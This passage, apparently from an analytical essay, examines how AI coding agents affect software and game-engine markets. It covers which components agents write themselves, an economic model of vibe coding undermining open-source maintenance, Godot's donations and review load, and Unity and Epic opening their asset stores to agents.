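The evidence that AI is drawing customers away from platforms is the weakest. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 18.6% of the 13,338 respondents who said what their in-house software was for were replacing a paid vendor. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team. On one Mac software catalogue, installations of Postman, a tool for testing web services, more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, even as its free rival Bruno grew to 54% of Postman's figure. Bruno is also older than ChatGPT, so it wasn't created because of AI agents.

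Large products are much harder to replace than a screen recorder. In autumn 2026 an open-source project called the Craft suite used agents to write 12 applications modelled on Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and similar programs. It reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but in its roadmaps the project rated the typical application only 50% ready for real work. A full game engine would be similarly hard to replace.

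Ong and Vikati's data help show which components agents can replace. Claude Code wrote its own solution in 12% of the cases where it made a clear choice, but the share varied a lot by task.

| Job | Claude Code wrote its own | Most common product |
|---|---|---|
| Switching features on and off for some users | 69% | LaunchDarkly, 21% |
| User log-in | 48% | NextAuth.js, 31% |
| Sending email | 22% | Resend, 63% |
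| Temporary storage for speed | 19% | Redis, 42% |
| Payments | 9%, all mock-ups | Stripe, 91% |
| Automated building and testing | 0% | GitHub Actions, 94% |

Claude Code replaced products that are mostly a modest amount of code. It kept Stripe and GitHub Actions, whose suppliers also run something customers can't create by writing code, such as a link to the banks or a fleet of computers.

By the same logic, the easiest game plug-ins to replace should be inventory systems, save files, dialogue boxes and small editor tools, because they are easy to describe and a tester can quickly see whether they work. Physics engines such as Havok are harder to replace because their value lies in years of corrections by many studios. Wwise, which includes a workspace for sound designers, and online multiplayer services, which need servers, are also harder to replace.

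The cheapest plug-ins may survive anyway. Ultra Dynamic Sky, an Unreal add-on for skies and weather, starts at $49.99 on Fab. That pays for 50 minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so using an agent to build a replacement saves money only if the developer can specify, test and finish it in less time than that. The maker can charge so little because many studios share the cost. Building makes more sense when no product quite fits the game, or when the maker has abandoned a plug-in the studio needs.

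A studio that has an agent write a plug-in may also find it easier to leave the engine, even if the plug-in saved no money, because the studio owns the source code and needs nobody's permission to translate it for another engine.

### Who looks after the free tools?

Agents build with free, open-source libraries, and somebody has to keep those libraries working. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, set out an economic model in which AI use undermines that work. (Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI agent.) The model works as follows:

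1. A developer pays to build a package without knowing how good it will be.
2. Once the quality is clear, the developer releases it for free if the expected reward covers a cost τ, which includes packaging, documentation and upkeep.
3. The reward is π per user, and takes forms such as paid work, reputation or sales of a paid version.
4. Each user picks a package and then either uses it directly or has an AI agent use it. The share of use that goes through AI is v.

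The key assumption is that only direct users bring developers a reward, because someone whose agent installs a library never reads its website, reports a fault or notices that the developer also sells something. The reward π is therefore proportional to 1 − v, where v is the share of use that goes through AI. The number of packages that developers release is proportional to π/τ, so it falls by 70% if 70% of use goes through AI.

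AI also lowers the cost of building packages, which encourages developers to build more of them. But with the values that Koren and colleagues prefer, the saving is only about 12% of the development cost when v is 70%. With the same values, their formulas give 74% fewer packages started and leave users 36% worse off, despite the help from AI. The reward per user could fall by at most 11% without reducing the number of developers who build packages.

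The best example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported that documentation visits had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%.

The best objection is that many maintainers don't depend on visitors. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly as their employees' working time. A company that pays an engineer to maintain a library it relies on has the same reason to do so whether people or agents install it. In the model, the number of developers would not fall if at least 84% of their reward came from sources that don't depend on visitors. Koren and colleagues think actual funding often falls well short of that, but they don't measure the share. The closest figure they give, that large enterprises account for over 69% of the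 market for open-source services, doesn't measure how developers are rewarded.

The model also holds the cost of upkeep, τ, fixed. If agents cut τ by 70% as well, π/τ wouldn't change and developers would release as many packages as before. Agents may reduce upkeep somewhat by fixing faults and writing documentation, but they also create work for maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI output, which volunteers still had to read.

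Malo and colleagues' figures show that new packages have so far become more common. This matches the model's short run, in which developers use AI but users still deal with projects directly. It isn't strong evidence against a later decline, because people may not maintain the new packages. In a small sample from Malo and colleagues, the typical open-source alternative from before ChatGPT had 167 contributors and the typical newer one had 4, though the older projects have had more time to attract contributors.

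AI is unlikely to be the main reason Godot's monthly donations have stayed flat while its use has grown, because donations were already flat in 2024, before agents could build much of a game. Godot Engine says its main social media communities doubled in size in about two years, so monthly income per member has roughly halved. The project suggests that new users may think the foundation is too well established to need money, that users may be content and unaware of what more donations would pay for, or that they may see Godot as the free alternative to the big engines.

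The donation record also leaves out one-time gifts, which include most company sponsorship. Until August 2025 it still counted some cancelled PayPal subscriptions, so earlier totals were too high. Donations rose after a fundraising campaign in December 2025, and the project concluded that asking is the best way to get more. This suggests that users donate when reminded, and people who work through an agent may see fewer reminders.

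Reviewing code could become a bigger problem for Godot than income. Hundreds of volunteers contribute to the engine, but donations pay for only a handful of developers. Agents already open many of the pull requests on GitHub, and each one that reaches Godot needs a reviewer who knows the engine well. If the number of pull requests doubles and donations stay flat, the project can't hire more reviewers. Unity and Epic can pay reviewers out of revenue, so a shortage of volunteers would hurt Godot more.

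### Letting agents into the asset store

In November 2026, Unity and Epic made it easier for AI agents to use assets from their stores. Indie Tooling's *Unity and Unreal now let AI agents into your asset library* (2026) reports that Unity opened a test version of its Asset Library on 23 November. Developers can now import a single barrel from a pack of 400 files. A command-line version lets Claude Code, Codex and other agents search the whole store and import anything that is free or that the developer already owns. The preview of Unreal Engine 5.9 has similar tools for Fab. Both companies' tools are still experimental.

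In the maze game, a developer could ask an agent to put a treasure chest at the exit. The agent would search the packs the developer bought years ago, find a chest with few enough triangles to draw quickly, import it and attach a Collider. Without this tool, the developer might have forgotten owning the chest and had an AI model generate a new one. By making old purchases more useful, the tool gives the developer another reason to stay with the engine.

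The agent can't buy anything in Unity because the tool has no command for it. Unity's store terms still let a developer install ordinary assets on any number of their own computers, but they license editor extensions and scripts per person, for two computers at most. A studio that runs agents on many machines at once could break the two-computer limit without noticing.

Unity and Unreal both have the new tools, so neither gains an advantage over the other. Both gain one over an engine with no store, because a new engine has no past purchases for an agent to search. AI companies also sell their products through these stores. Fab lists AI assistants for Unreal alongside skies and city packs, and one assistant starts at $324.99, more than six times the price of Ultra Dynamic Sky.

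Art is the least secure part of this advantage, because most of it carries over between engines and Fab has a section for Unity as well as Unreal. Unity seems to expect art packs to stay valuable, since it has bought Synty, which makes the popular POLYGON series. If AI models learn to generate good art in a consistent style within seconds, a library of purchased art will do less to keep a studio on its current engine.
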